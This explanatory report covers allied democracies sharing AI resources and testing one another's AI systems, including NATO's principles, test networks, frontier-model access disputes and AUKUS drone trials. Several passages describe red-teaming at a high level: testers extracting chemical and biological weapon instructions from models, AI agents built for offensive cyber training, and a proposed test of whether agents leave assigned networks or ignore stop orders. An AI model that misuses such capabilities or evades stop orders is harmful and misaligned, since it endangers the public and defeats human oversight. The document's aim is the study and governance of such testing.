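# Shared AI development and joint risk testing among NATO countries and other allied democracies

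## What allies might share, and which groupings they could use

Allied democracies can share what goes into AI development or comes out of it, such as computing power, test results or the models themselves. They can also check one another's AI systems for dangers. Governments, researchers and company leaders have proposed both, usually for countries that already cooperate on defence or economic policy through NATO, the G7 group of rich democracies or smaller partnerships in the Indo-Pacific. Most proposals concern the most capable systems, because those might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and because very few countries build them.

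### Models and tests

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into text, code, images or a decision. Most models today learn from data during training, when the developer's computers adjust a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers are good. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computer chips can run and alter the model, so companies closely guard the weights of their best models.

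A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest current level of capability, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The boundary is vague. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe frontier models only as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines them by capability and sets no fixed threshold for the computing power a developer used. Under all these definitions, the set of frontier models changes as the technology advances, so an agreement among allies that listed models by name would soon be out of date.

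An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. Like a driving test, it sets every candidate the same tasks and marks them the same way. The tasks might be answering a few hundred questions on virology or breaking into a simulated company network. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the areas British testers cover: cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence on people.

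Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a system to find its weaknesses before others do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, red-teams frontier models. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI's roughly 100 employees found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons.

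In pre-release testing, an outside body tests a model before the developer makes it available, so the developer can still fix any problems found. The tests may be evaluations, red-teaming or both. A US executive order of June 2026 told officials to design a voluntary scheme of this kind. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" (outsiders who get early access) receive the model. Developers may work with the government to identify these partners.

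### Six depths of pooling

Pooling here means countries sharing any inputs or outputs of AI work. It ranges from emailing a test report to running a common laboratory, and the more extensive forms are harder to undo.

Exchanging findings is the least demanding form of cooperation. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, examined what the British institute and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could safely share with an international network of similar bodies. Thurnherr concluded that they could share lessons on how to run an institute and definitions of an "AI incident" with the whole network, but should decide case by case whether to share test results for models already on the market. They should keep results for unreleased models out of the network, though they might still share them privately with a close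 ally. The sending country gains some trust, partners who see the risks in the same way, and more people working on the same problems, but it gives up some secrecy. A leaked result can point a rival or a criminal towards a capability they had not thought to look for, and a company may stop cooperating if its confidential results are sent abroad. The receiving country gives up almost nothing, so the exchange is lopsided as long as a couple of countries do most of the testing.

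Allies can go further and agree on which models to test, what tasks to use, and how to score the answers. Each government can then interpret the others' results. Developers face one set of demands instead of several, and have less reason to move to wherever the standards are weakest. The drawback is that a shared method is harder to correct once several governments have built on it. Thurnherr would share standards and testing software by default but is warier of sharing complete test procedures, because the techniques examiners use to draw out a model's dangerous abilities work equally well for attackers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) rates the chance that such methods would advance a partner's own AI as minimal to moderate. That rating was for rivals, so the concern should be smaller among allies.

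Allied militaries have long run tests together. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, described agreements that let the United States and its allies use each other's test sites and pay per use, so they do not need to fund a common site. The agreements also let a country post its own staff to a partner's facility. Sharing sites saves money and produces better evidence, because a system that behaves predictably on an unfamiliar foreign range is better proven than one that has passed only at home. But the owner has to let a partner watch the system fail, and Stanley-Lockman expected some allies to withhold test data for that reason. Sharing tests for biological or cyber dangers also risks exposing the sensitive specialist knowledge in the questions.

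Partners can be given different levels of access to a model. The most basic level that Brundage and colleagues describe is sending it questions through an ordinary interface with generous usage limits. Deeper access can include the model's internal calculations, its weights, permission to retrain it, or a version without its safety guardrails, which lets testers see how much harm the model could do if those guardrails failed. A partner with access can check claims for itself, and may also get to use the model, for instance to find holes in the partner's own software. The country where the model was made loses exclusivity, and every extra account or copy is another opportunity for theft. Thurnherr would therefore withhold both pre-release access and weights from a broad network. Sealed computing environments, which prevent the tester from copying the model and the developer from watching the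 test, might ease the problem. The non-profit OpenMined has tried one with AISI and the American developer Anthropic, but as of January 2026 only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Allies could also share computing power and data. A country that borrows chips gets capacity that would take it years to build, but the lender can cut off access. The lender gains influence over the work and has fewer chips for its own researchers. Few countries could lend chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Defence agreements can carry annexes that list exactly which technical data two countries may exchange (one between the United States and Israel dates from 1970), but contractors often own the data, and a government cannot hand over what belongs to a company. Engineers can train a model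 where the data is stored, so that no raw data crosses a border. In 2021 Stanley-Lockman put the computing cost of that method at about ten times that of ordinary training.

In the deepest form of cooperation, allies would build a model jointly, combining money, chips, data and staff. A country that could never afford a frontier model alone would get a share in one, and some protection against a foreign supplier cutting it off, but it would give up sole control. The partners would have to settle who holds the weights, who may use the model and for what, and who can halt the training. Military software offers a small precedent. In November 2018 the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) tried out a control program in Australia, with components from four of them, that aimed to let one operator direct 17 different uncrewed vehicles. Each country could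 write its own component and keep it, but a single model's weights can't be divided that way, so a partner that left the project could take either a full copy or nothing.

### Why pooling and checking pull apart

Mutual checking is an arrangement in which one country's experts test another country's AI systems and can report what they find. Its aim differs from that of pooling, although proposals often present the two as one policy. Pooling is meant to save time and money, because two institutes that split a list of tests finish sooner than two that each work through all of it. Mutual checking duplicates tests on purpose, so that the second test is designed and run by different people who have no stake in the result.

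According to Brundage and colleagues, that independence requires lead auditors to have no direct financial stake in the company they examine, pay that does not depend on the verdict, and no reason to fear losing future work or access over an unfavourable one. The pool of testers should also be large and varied, because a handful of regulars could become a single point of failure. The proposal concerns auditors of private companies, but the reasoning applies fairly well to states, and it raises a problem for the deeper forms of pooling. A government that has paid for a third of a joint model has a reason not to find it unsafe. A government that gets access to a model as a favour, and wants to keep it, has a similar but weaker reason.

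Testers also need to be independent of each other. Suppose Britain writes a test for biological risks and four allies adopt it unchanged. If the test leaves out one route to a weapon, all five countries will miss it, and five passes will look like much stronger evidence than they are. Thurnherr calls this danger a research "monoculture" and argues that some duplication is worthwhile in a young field. This is in tension with the same paper's case for sharing, which counts avoiding duplicated work as a benefit.

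Allies can share definitions, testing software and secure rooms without compromising anyone's judgement, provided that each country still picks some of its own tasks and attackers and writes its own verdict. Two institutes lose little independence by comparing results after both have finished, but a good deal by settling the questions and scoring together from the start. Independent testing is hardest for a jointly built model, because every partner is a builder and a credible outside tester has to come from elsewhere.

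### Five groupings

Allies would need a forum to agree on all this. The table covers four existing groupings and one that has only been proposed, the D10.

| Grouping | Members | Purpose | Legal basis | Can it bind its members? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | 32 countries in Europe and North America | Collective defence | Washington Treaty, 1949 | Only by consensus, so each member must first agree |
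| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US; the EU also takes part | Coordination on the economy, security and other global problems | None; an informal forum | No |
| D10 (proposed) | The G7 plus Australia, India and South Korea | Cooperation among leading democracies, including on technology | None | No |
| AUKUS | Australia, the UK and the US | Defence technology, including nuclear-powered submarines | Leaders' statement of 2021; a separate treaty covers naval nuclear propulsion | Not as a body; the treaty binds the three on submarines |
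| Quad | Australia, India, Japan and the US | A stable and prosperous Indo-Pacific | None; a diplomatic partnership | No |

NATO has the firmest legal footing, but it says it takes no votes at any level, so one reluctant government out of 32 can hold up a common testing rule. Stanley-Lockman also observed that members found it easier to agree on NATO's technical standards than to put them into practice at home. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), the G7 has no legal existence or permanent secretariat, and the country holding the yearly presidency supplies the staff and organizes the meetings. DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, calls the Quad a "diplomatic partnership", and the Quad produces joint statements and projects.

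Membership is also a problem. The United States belongs to all five groupings and Britain to four, but South Korea, which has a real AI industry, is included only in the grouping that does not exist. In 2025, Victor Cha, John Hamre and John Ikenberry proposed closing that gap by adding Australia, South Korea and perhaps Spain to the G7, which they would also give a permanent secretariat (G7 Research Group, 2026).

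Legal commitments can also come from more routine documents. The pay-per-use test agreements, for example, already provide a legal way to share test data, and in 2021 the United States had separate agreements with eleven countries. Australia was the only one in the Indo-Pacific, so Japan, South Korea and India would each have needed a new agreement.

### Whose models?

These governments own little of what they would be pooling. Stanford HAI found that companies made 91.6% of the notable models released in 2025, based on a hand-picked, incomplete list from the research group Epoch AI. The list credits 50 models to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea and one each to Canada, France and the United Kingdom. The United States therefore made 50 of the 58 models from the five allies listed. "Notable" is a broader label than "frontier", so the American share of the allies' frontier models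 is probably higher.

Governments own their test results, methods, testers' time and some computing power, which is one reason the shallow forms of pooling are much easier to arrange. Access to the models depends on the companies. Even Britain's testing is voluntary, although its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has not ruled out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). If an American president promised that allies could examine the next frontier model, the company that owned it, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, would have to consent, or Congress would have to compel it. The US government can block access more easily, because export controls can already stop foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information. An ally that wants to test an American model may therefore need permission from both the developer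 and the US government.

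## NATO: common principles, test centres and exercises with frontier models

NATO writes standards, runs exercises and buys equipment for its own headquarters, but it does not train frontier models. Its 32 member countries buy and control most of what their forces use. NATO's AI work follows the same division. Allies have agreed on principles and opened a network of test centres to start-ups, and by late 2026 they were using American frontier models to defend NATO's computers. In nearly all of this work, testers check whether a system is useful, secure and compatible with other countries' equipment. Far less of it involves one ally examining another's AI for dangers.

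### Six principles, checked mostly at home

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021. In it, allies promised that any AI application they develop or consider deploying will follow six principles throughout its life.

| Principle | What allies committed to |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply |
| Responsibility and accountability | Use appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility |
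| Explainability and traceability | Make applications understandable enough to review, with checks by NATO, by the country concerned or by both |
| Reliability | Give each application explicit, well-defined uses, and test its safety, security and robustness within those uses |
| Governability | Keep people able to notice unintended behaviour and to disengage or switch off the system |
| Bias mitigation | Take active steps to reduce unintended bias in applications and data |

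The principles are a baseline that leaves existing legal obligations and allies' own rules in place. NATO wanted common principles partly because forces from several countries often share a headquarters, and an officer who relies on another ally's software needs some assurance that its makers followed similar rules.

The principles are weak on verification because they let each ally check its own systems. For both explainability and reliability, they allow procedures at "NATO and/or national" level. Spain could therefore certify its own surveillance software, and Norway would have no right under the principles to repeat the test. An ally may invite others to test its systems but is not required to.

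The reliability principle is also a poor fit for frontier models. A good set of tests can cover a program that only spots mines in sonar images, but a frontier model can summarise reports, write code and find security flaws in software. If a headquarters buys one to summarise reports and tests only the summaries, it won't learn what an intruder with a stolen login could do with the model's other abilities. In its revised 2024 strategy, NATO acknowledged that frontier models serve many purposes and carry different risks from narrow systems, but it left the six principles unchanged.

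Two other commitments from 2021 are closer to a search for dangers. NATO said it would assess risks or impacts before deploying AI, and that allies should develop security audits for "stress-testing" their systems. The audits resemble red-teaming, although they were mainly aimed at outside interference, such as an enemy feeding a system false data. If an audit finds a problem, operators can switch the system off under the governability principle. The published strategy contains no duty to warn other allies who use the same software, and no penalty for continuing to use the system.

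Allied defence ministers created the Data and AI Review Board, a group of national experts, in October 2022 to put the principles into practice. Its first job was to write a certification standard, including quality controls and steps for reducing risk, that engineers and companies could apply to new projects. NATO hoped to finish the standard by the end of 2023. In the 2024 revision, NATO still listed a growing range of standards, assessment templates and review processes among the outcomes it wanted. The board can help a project team assess its own work, but each ally decides what its forces use.

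### The planned testing landscape

By 2024 generative AI was in wide use, and NATO wanted to adopt it quickly. The goals of its revised strategy included the "key elements" of an alliance-wide landscape for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. In engineering, verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. A translation program could pass verification by reaching the accuracy figure in its contract, yet fail validation because it mistranslates soldiers' slang.

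NATO planned to build this testing landscape from existing facilities. Allied test sites should be able to judge whether an application is safe to use and follows the six principles under varied technical and operational conditions. NATO also acknowledged that it needed to know more about which laboratories, skilled testers and certification services were available, including "public and private AI safety bodies". For frontier models, the safety bodies matter most, because civilian institutes such as AISI have the experience of testing them. Working with those institutes would probably help more than adding military test sites.

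The revision also encouraged joint AI research among allies, partner countries, companies and universities. One channel is NATO's Science for Peace and Security Programme, which supports research projects, workshops and training courses across allied and partner countries. This shared development is much more limited than building a common model.

The test sites belong to the network of DIANA, a NATO body that helps start-ups work on defence problems. According to NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2025), the network has more than 180 test centres and more than 20 accelerator sites, where start-ups receive business training. The test centres are laboratories, testbeds and outdoor ranges at universities and research centres in Europe and North America, which applied to join through their national defence ministries. They cover nine fields, from quantum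 technology to hypersonic flight, so AI is only part of their work.

DIANA gives access to the test centres only to innovators who win a place in one of its challenge programmes. Each challenge is a call for technology that could solve a defence problem and also sell on the civilian market. Winners receive grants without giving up shares in their company, and mentors and investors help them find customers. Some may also receive money from the NATO Innovation Fund, a €1 billion venture capital fund set up by 24 allies, not including the United States, Canada or France. The fund is meant to invest over 15 years, which averages less than €70 million a year across many companies. The scheme suits a small company with a new sensor or security software, but has little to offer a frontier developer.

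NATO's account of DIANA includes no rule on who sees test results, whether other allies can ask for a test report, or whether a centre must pass on a dangerous finding. DIANA's board has one representative from each member country and reports to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, but its task is to govern DIANA. Presumably the company being tested gets its own results and decides who else sees them, at least until a defence ministry wants to buy the product. A Danish company might well run its tests in Italy, with outside testers and an unfamiliar site, but the tests would still serve its product development, and neither government would have asked the other to prove anything.

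### How a new system reaches NATO's networks

A Portuguese start-up, for example, might build a program that uses a language model to pick out likely intrusions from a military network's alerts. It could enter a DIANA challenge, win a grant and book time at a university laboratory in Estonia to measure how many intrusions the program misses. A bad result at this stage does little harm, since the engineers can change the program and try again.

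Many promising prototypes then wait years for a buyer. To shorten the wait, NATO leaders approved the Rapid Adoption Action Plan at their summit in The Hague in June 2025. Suciu (2026), in *The National Interest*, says it aims to get new technology into allied forces much faster. Allies are generally meant to adopt new products within 24 months. The plan's proposed "innovation ranges" would let companies and military users try out products together in realistic conditions. There, the start-up might learn that tired staff ignore its program's warnings on a night shift, which a laboratory test might not show. The ranges could also support mutual checking if officers from several countries each chose some of the trials and wrote their own verdicts. However, the plan is meant to speed up adoption, and its tight deadline puts pressure on anyone who wants to repeat a test.

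The program must also work alongside other countries' systems. NATO tests this at CWIX, a yearly exercise in Poland where engineers connect national systems and check that they exchange information correctly. According to the Joint Force Training Centre's *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (2026), the June 2026 exercise drew more than 4,000 participants from over 40 NATO and partner countries, the most so far. The centre insists that CWIX is a working exercise and not a demonstration, though countries do use it to show off their products. Canada's cyber command took a home-grown AI analysis tool there in 2025. Daniel, a public affairs officer for the command, called the demonstration a success in *CAFCYBERCOM showcases new AI cyber tool at NATO exercise* (2026). CWIX can show that two systems exchange messages correctly, but this does not establish that the AI behind a message can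 be trusted.

The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 sets rules for NATO's own bodies but only advises member countries to follow them. The rules become mandatory for a country when it joins the shared networks that carry allied consultations and NATO-led operations. This condition is the closest thing NATO has to enforcement in digital matters, and it doesn't require anyone to pass a law.

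On AI, however, the strategy mostly emphasises speed. NATO wants to accelerate the wide use of AI "with consideration for" the six principles, a looser phrase than the 2021 promise to act "in accordance with" them. Its example measures of progress include effectiveness gains from AI and the share of missions that use cloud services, but none covers AI failures or breaches of the principles. NATO also plans common platforms for sharing data, digital services and computing resources, with each country controlling its own data. If allies build them, the platforms could host joint tests fairly cheaply.

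NATO used this route with a big supplier, the American company Palantir, for its largest AI purchase so far. Palantir's Maven Smart System gathers information from many military sources and uses AI to help commanders understand it. NATO bought a version in March 2025, about six months after setting out its requirements. The system reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). The whole process took roughly 21 months, within the 24-month limit.

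Staff tested Maven in several exercises over the preceding year. In one called Steadfast Deterrence, it automated parts of the script and the responses of the opposing forces. NATO's Security Accreditation Board separately cleared it for the classified network, but this clearance concerns the protection of secrets and doesn't show that Maven gives commanders good advice. The Joint Warfare Centre says Maven can run any AI model, and names the French company Mistral and the American company Meta as suppliers. NATO therefore doesn't have to depend on one model, but the model can change after the platform has been tested in exercises. Each new model needs its own tests, and the centre's account doesn't mention who would run them.

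### Ankara and the argument over access

By the summer of 2026, allies were more worried about models that could break into computers than about Maven. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) draws on Politico's reporting to describe the mood before NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. New models from Anthropic and OpenAI could find and exploit security flaws better than most human specialists. In a government test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours.

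A defender with a model like Mythos can repair security holes before anyone else finds them, while an ally without one is exposed if its attackers have one. American security agencies were already testing Mythos for both cyber defence and espionage. At first only a few other countries, including Britain, could evaluate it, and EU institutions publicly demanded access. The US government had swung between export controls and wider allied access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos with selected organisations. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued that allies could use the same capabilities as their adversaries if they moved first.

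The US government and the companies decided who got access, and NATO had no say. The alliance promises to defend all 32 members equally, but it had no agreed position on which of them should be able to test or use the models. Stanciuc expected the official summit to barely mention the subject.

The dispute also confused access for testing with access for use. A country that only uses a model to patch its own networks may learn little about what it would help others do. Most of the European pressure seems to have been for use, understandably, given the fear of attack. NATO's access to a leading American developer's cybersecurity models that autumn was also for use.

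### OpenAI's models at NATO

OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on 17 November 2026, describes the company's work with the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks and buys much of its technology. The agency gives NATO's core institutions access to OpenAI's advanced cybersecurity models through Daybreak, a programme for vetted defenders. Permitted uses include reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, confirming suspected flaws and testing repairs.

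NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. A token is a fragment of text, usually shorter than a word, so this is over 200 billion words of input and output, though much of it was probably code and computer logs. The figure indicates heavy use but does not measure how many flaws NATO found or repaired. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Dylan Browne, who heads the NATO agency, told OpenAI that growing use would help the agency understand costs, compare competing products and make better purchasing decisions.

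Earlier that month, officers had tried the technology at Crossed Swords, an exercise run by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn. It trains people to attack computer networks as well as defend them. Dall and Hladky, who directed the 2025 exercise for the centre, describe it in *Exercise Crossed Swords*. About 240 people from 40 countries took part. Two cyber headquarters planned operations and specialists carried them out, working with legal advisers, information operations staff and special forces. The exercise's design already included AI experiments.

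The 2026 exercise ran from 2 to 6 November with about 250 participants, and included OpenAI's Daybreak for the first time. *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (Fox and Lion, 2026) reports that participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on human oversight. An agent is a program in which a model carries out a series of steps with little prompting in between, such as scanning a network, choosing a tool and trying it. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI helped the operators. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the agents as part of offensive training. Daybreak is for defenders doing authorised work, so attacks in an exercise don't fit that purpose perfectly, although defenders do need to practise against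 realistic attackers.

Neither Zorz nor Fox and Lion gives any scores from the exercise, and there is no published count of how often the agents succeeded, how they compared with human teams or how often a person had to step in. The participants did evaluate their agents, so the organisers may well have such figures. As far as outsiders can see, the exercise tested whether military teams could build useful agents for cyber operations and keep control of them.

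In a test of the model's risks, the testers would have tried to make an agent leave its assigned network, ignore an order to stop or help someone without authorisation, and they would probably have wanted a version without its usual safeguards. They would also have needed some independence from the supplier. At Crossed Swords, OpenAI controlled access and helped the people trying its product, which is sensible for training but wouldn't produce an independent verdict. Anadolu Ajansı's *OpenAI, siber güvenlik modellerini NATO'nun erişimine sunacak* (2026) reports that OpenAI stressed its adherence to NATO's principle of responsible and safe AI use, but no NATO body has published a test to back this up.

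Civilian work has produced better figures. Zorz reports that the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, used OpenAI's help to find four flaws in programs that EU bodies rely on, and that fixes are available for all four. Poland's national cyber response team found six more in the operating system of MikroTik network equipment, directing the models itself and checking the findings on real devices. The manufacturer released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had seen.

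In a larger review, ENISA and the EU's own response team, CERT-EU, examined 27 software projects with several frontier models. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95% of them, which is a low rate of false alarms. However, the percentage does not measure how many real flaws the models missed, and the review covered source code, whereas an attacker faces a live system. Both results concern the models' usefulness, but they help explain the Ankara dispute, since countries without such models have more unrepaired flaws than they need to.

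France, Germany and Poland also gained access for their national cyber agencies, and Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that NATO had increased its spending on cyber defence tenfold by December 2026. Attackers had used AI in recent breaches of American and Canadian systems, while allied defenders were using it to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

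### Military AI without the United States

A week after OpenAI's announcement, the International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), an Estonian research institute, argued in *Europeanising NATO: Artificial Intelligence* that European allies should prepare to manage without American AI. It noted that the United States dominates both the AI industry and the military use of AI, while European forces use the technology much less evenly. The institute said that if Europe is to carry more of its own defence, it must be able to coordinate operations with advanced models even when the United States does not take part. That would require faster and safer deployment and a complete European AI industry.

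The argument concerns the six principles as much as dependence. American leadership had held the allies together on responsible military AI, and Europeans assumed that weapons they bought from the United States would continue to meet the common standard. The institute thinks that assumption is no longer safe. In its view, competition with China drove the second Trump administration to discard many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. The institute cites a presidential memorandum calling for faster military adoption of frontier AI, and a Pentagon strategy with the same aims. Europeans, by contrast, still treat safety, transparency and accountability as conditions for rapid adoption.

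If the institute is right, the gap in NATO's checking becomes more serious. National self-certification is tolerable while allies broadly share a standard. Once the largest supplier cares less about that standard, its customers need to test what they buy, and the principles give them no right to inspect an American system. A buyer can refuse to sign without a test, but for some capabilities it may have no other supplier.

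A European model would reduce the risk of being cut off, but it would not by itself be safer, and it would be expensive for countries that build so few notable models today. Maven, NATO's American-made platform, can already run a French model, which suggests a less drastic option. European allies could keep at least one domestic model ready for essential tasks and use the best American ones for everything else. This would protect them from a sudden loss of access, though the domestic model would probably have weaker cyber capabilities than the models they had lost.

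The EU's existing law can't fill the gap in checking, because the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Twenty-three countries belong to both the EU and NATO, and a company selling one general-purpose model to all of them faces two regimes. EU law covers the model on the civilian market, while a purely military version is subject to national law, the laws of war and NATO's principles. A European defence ministry might therefore know more about the civilian version of a model than about the version its soldiers use.

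### Could NATO carry joint risk testing?

NATO's best asset is its ability to handle secrets. Few international bodies could safely share a report on how a model broke into a power company's network. According to Janes, the cyber range in Tallinn that hosted the exercise Cyber Coalition in 2025 is accredited up to NATO Secret. More than 1,300 people took part in that exercise, most of them remotely, so allies already know how to work together on a sensitive scenario from many places.

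Secrecy would also keep the findings from some organisations that need them, since civilian institutes, hospitals and most software companies have no access to NATO Secret material. A developer cannot fix a flaw it does not know about. NATO would need a routine way to release part of a report to outsiders, and this would lead to arguments over classification.

Common standards are another of NATO's strengths, especially since the Digital Strategy made compliance a condition of joining shared networks. NATO could also require any country connecting an AI system to hand over the system's test results or let a team from two other allies examine it. But NATO decides by consensus, so any member could block this requirement, and the United States would have the most reason to because it has the most systems to open to inspection.

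Consensus is less of a barrier to voluntary work. Cyber Coalition 2025 went ahead with 29 allies and seven partner countries, including Japan and South Korea, although Greece, Luxembourg and Montenegro stayed out. The NATO Innovation Fund also started with a group of willing allies. About ten countries could test a model together at a NATO facility and share the results among themselves without asking the other members to accept their conclusions. Those conclusions would carry less authority, but the countries could start within about a year.

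NATO's military scope is a harder problem. Defending against cyber attacks is part of its work, and its exercises give it people who know how attackers behave. But someone who asks a public chatbot for help making a biological virus is mainly a problem for health ministries, police and civilian regulators. Although NATO could contribute some expertise in biological defence, it would be an odd choice to judge whether a consumer product is safe.

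NATO cannot order a developer to submit a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Its influence comes from its contracts as a customer. The communications agency could, for example, refuse to renew a contract unless the supplier let NATO's testers examine the model and share their findings with every member. A platform that runs several models would make this threat more believable, because NATO could switch. But the leverage would cover only what NATO buys, and a company with a far better model than its rivals could probably refuse the terms.

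On this evidence, NATO is in a good position to run joint cyber tests for military users, but not to judge frontier models on behalf of the public. Crossed Swords already has the people, the network and the model for a cyber test, but part of the exercise would need a new purpose to become a risk test. The organisers would have to assign one team to make the agents misbehave, keep OpenAI out of the scoring and agree in advance who receives the report.

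The United States has also led a looser military forum, the AI Partnership for Defense. The Pentagon's AI office founded it in September 2020 with 12 other countries, including Australia, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined in 2021. The forum does not need agreement among NATO's 32 governments, and it includes Asian allies that NATO can invite only as partners. Its members compare policies, data practices and ways of training staff, but they did not commit to testing one another's systems. Because the forum is a Pentagon initiative, its value depends on how much a particular American administration cares about responsible military AI. The United States has used a much smaller group, AUKUS, for joint field trials of AI on drones and other vehicles.

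## AUKUS and the Quad: joint trials and shared standards in the Indo-Pacific

AUKUS is best known for Pillar I, its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Under Pillar II, Australia, Britain and the United States jointly develop other military technology. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Advanced Capabilities* lists six fields, including undersea warfare, quantum technology, and autonomy and AI. Since 2023 the partners have run each other's AI on drones and patrol aircraft, and Australian scientists have attacked British and American robots to find their weak points. The Quad, which links Australia and the United States with India and Japan, has kept to research grants, technical standards and, more recently, funding to spread AI across the region.

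### Drones that swapped models

In April 2023 the three AUKUS countries flew a group of drones over Salisbury Plain in southern England. The drones' AI had to detect and track military vehicles in real time. More than 70 service personnel, defence civilians and contractors took part, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023). The ministry's research agency, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), organised the trial, and American air force and army laboratories joined it. The aircraft included a British Ghost drone and an Australian CT220. The vehicles on the ground included a Challenger 2 tank, a hired self-propelled gun and an old Eastern Bloc troop carrier.

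The ministry claimed that exchanging AI models between the three countries and retraining models in flight were both world firsts. The teams had developed the models jointly and ran them on drones from different countries. For a model to work on another country's drone, the drone's computer has to be able to run it, the drone's sensors have to supply data in a form the model can use, and the teams have to label targets in the same way.

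The teams on Salisbury Plain retrained the models to recognise new targets, which engineers generally do by training a model further on examples of the new object. They then shared the updated models with their partners while the mission continued. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) confirmed that both the retraining and the sharing were firsts, and said that an Australian delegation watched the trial at Upavon airfield on 28 April. It added that the retraining happened "at the edge", meaning on computers close to the action instead of in a distant data centre.

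Both ministries reported that the exchange worked, but neither announcement includes performance figures. Outsiders cannot tell what share of the vehicles the drones found, how often they mistook one vehicle for another, or whether the models got worse at recognising the original targets after being retrained on new ones, a common side effect.

Retraining a model in flight also makes it harder to certify. Stanley-Lockman warned in 2021 that engineers can validate such systems only for the setting they test them in, and that existing certificates do not cover behaviour a system learns later. If one country retrains a model badly and its partners load the update within minutes, all three have the same fault before anyone has checked for it. Militaries value the method for its speed, so a long check before each update would defeat the purpose. A quick automatic test on a fixed set of old targets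 might be a reasonable compromise, though it would miss unusual errors.

### Australia attacks its allies' robots

The partners came closer to checking each other's systems in their next trial, TORVICE (Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment). It ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia, as Savage (2024) reported for the defence publisher Janes. Britain and the United States provided robotic ground vehicles, some standing in for mobile missile launchers, and Australia provided the attackers.

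The vehicles were unarmed. During missions such as scouting a route, Australian scientists disrupted them with electronic warfare (for instance, jamming radio signals), aimed lasers at their optical sensors and interfered with the signals they used for position and time, such as GPS. The trial tested whether the vehicles could complete their missions and keep their network connected, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024). Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI and autonomy, called the work "rigorous red teaming".

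This arrangement is good for finding faults because Australia had no vehicle of its own in the trial, so its scientists had no product to protect. They also worked in their own country, with equipment that the vehicles' makers did not control. NATO's test centres, by contrast, mostly serve companies that want to improve products they hope to sell.

However, Australia was still a partner in the programme and wanted the technology to succeed. The attacks described in public also targeted only sensors, radio links and navigation. None of the three governments mentioned an attempt to fool the AI directly, for example with a painted pattern that makes a model mistake a truck for a bush. A vehicle that survived a month of jamming could still be easy to trick this way.

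Dstl's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* says that the partners wanted to find and fix vulnerabilities, and that the results would make their systems more resilient. Neither it nor the US Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) reports how many people took part, how many missions failed or what faults were found. The secrecy is understandable, since a list of successful attacks would help an enemy, but it means that only the three governments know whether anyone fixed the faults. Nothing they published would allow Australia to stop its partners from using a vehicle that had failed.

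### British software on American aircraft

The partners' work on finding submarines is closer to everyday use. Patrol aircraft drop sonobuoys, floating devices that listen underwater and radio the sound back. A search can produce more data than the crew can comfortably examine, and most of it is noise from waves, whales and merchant ships. An algorithm can sort the recordings and point the crew to the signals most likely to come from a submarine.

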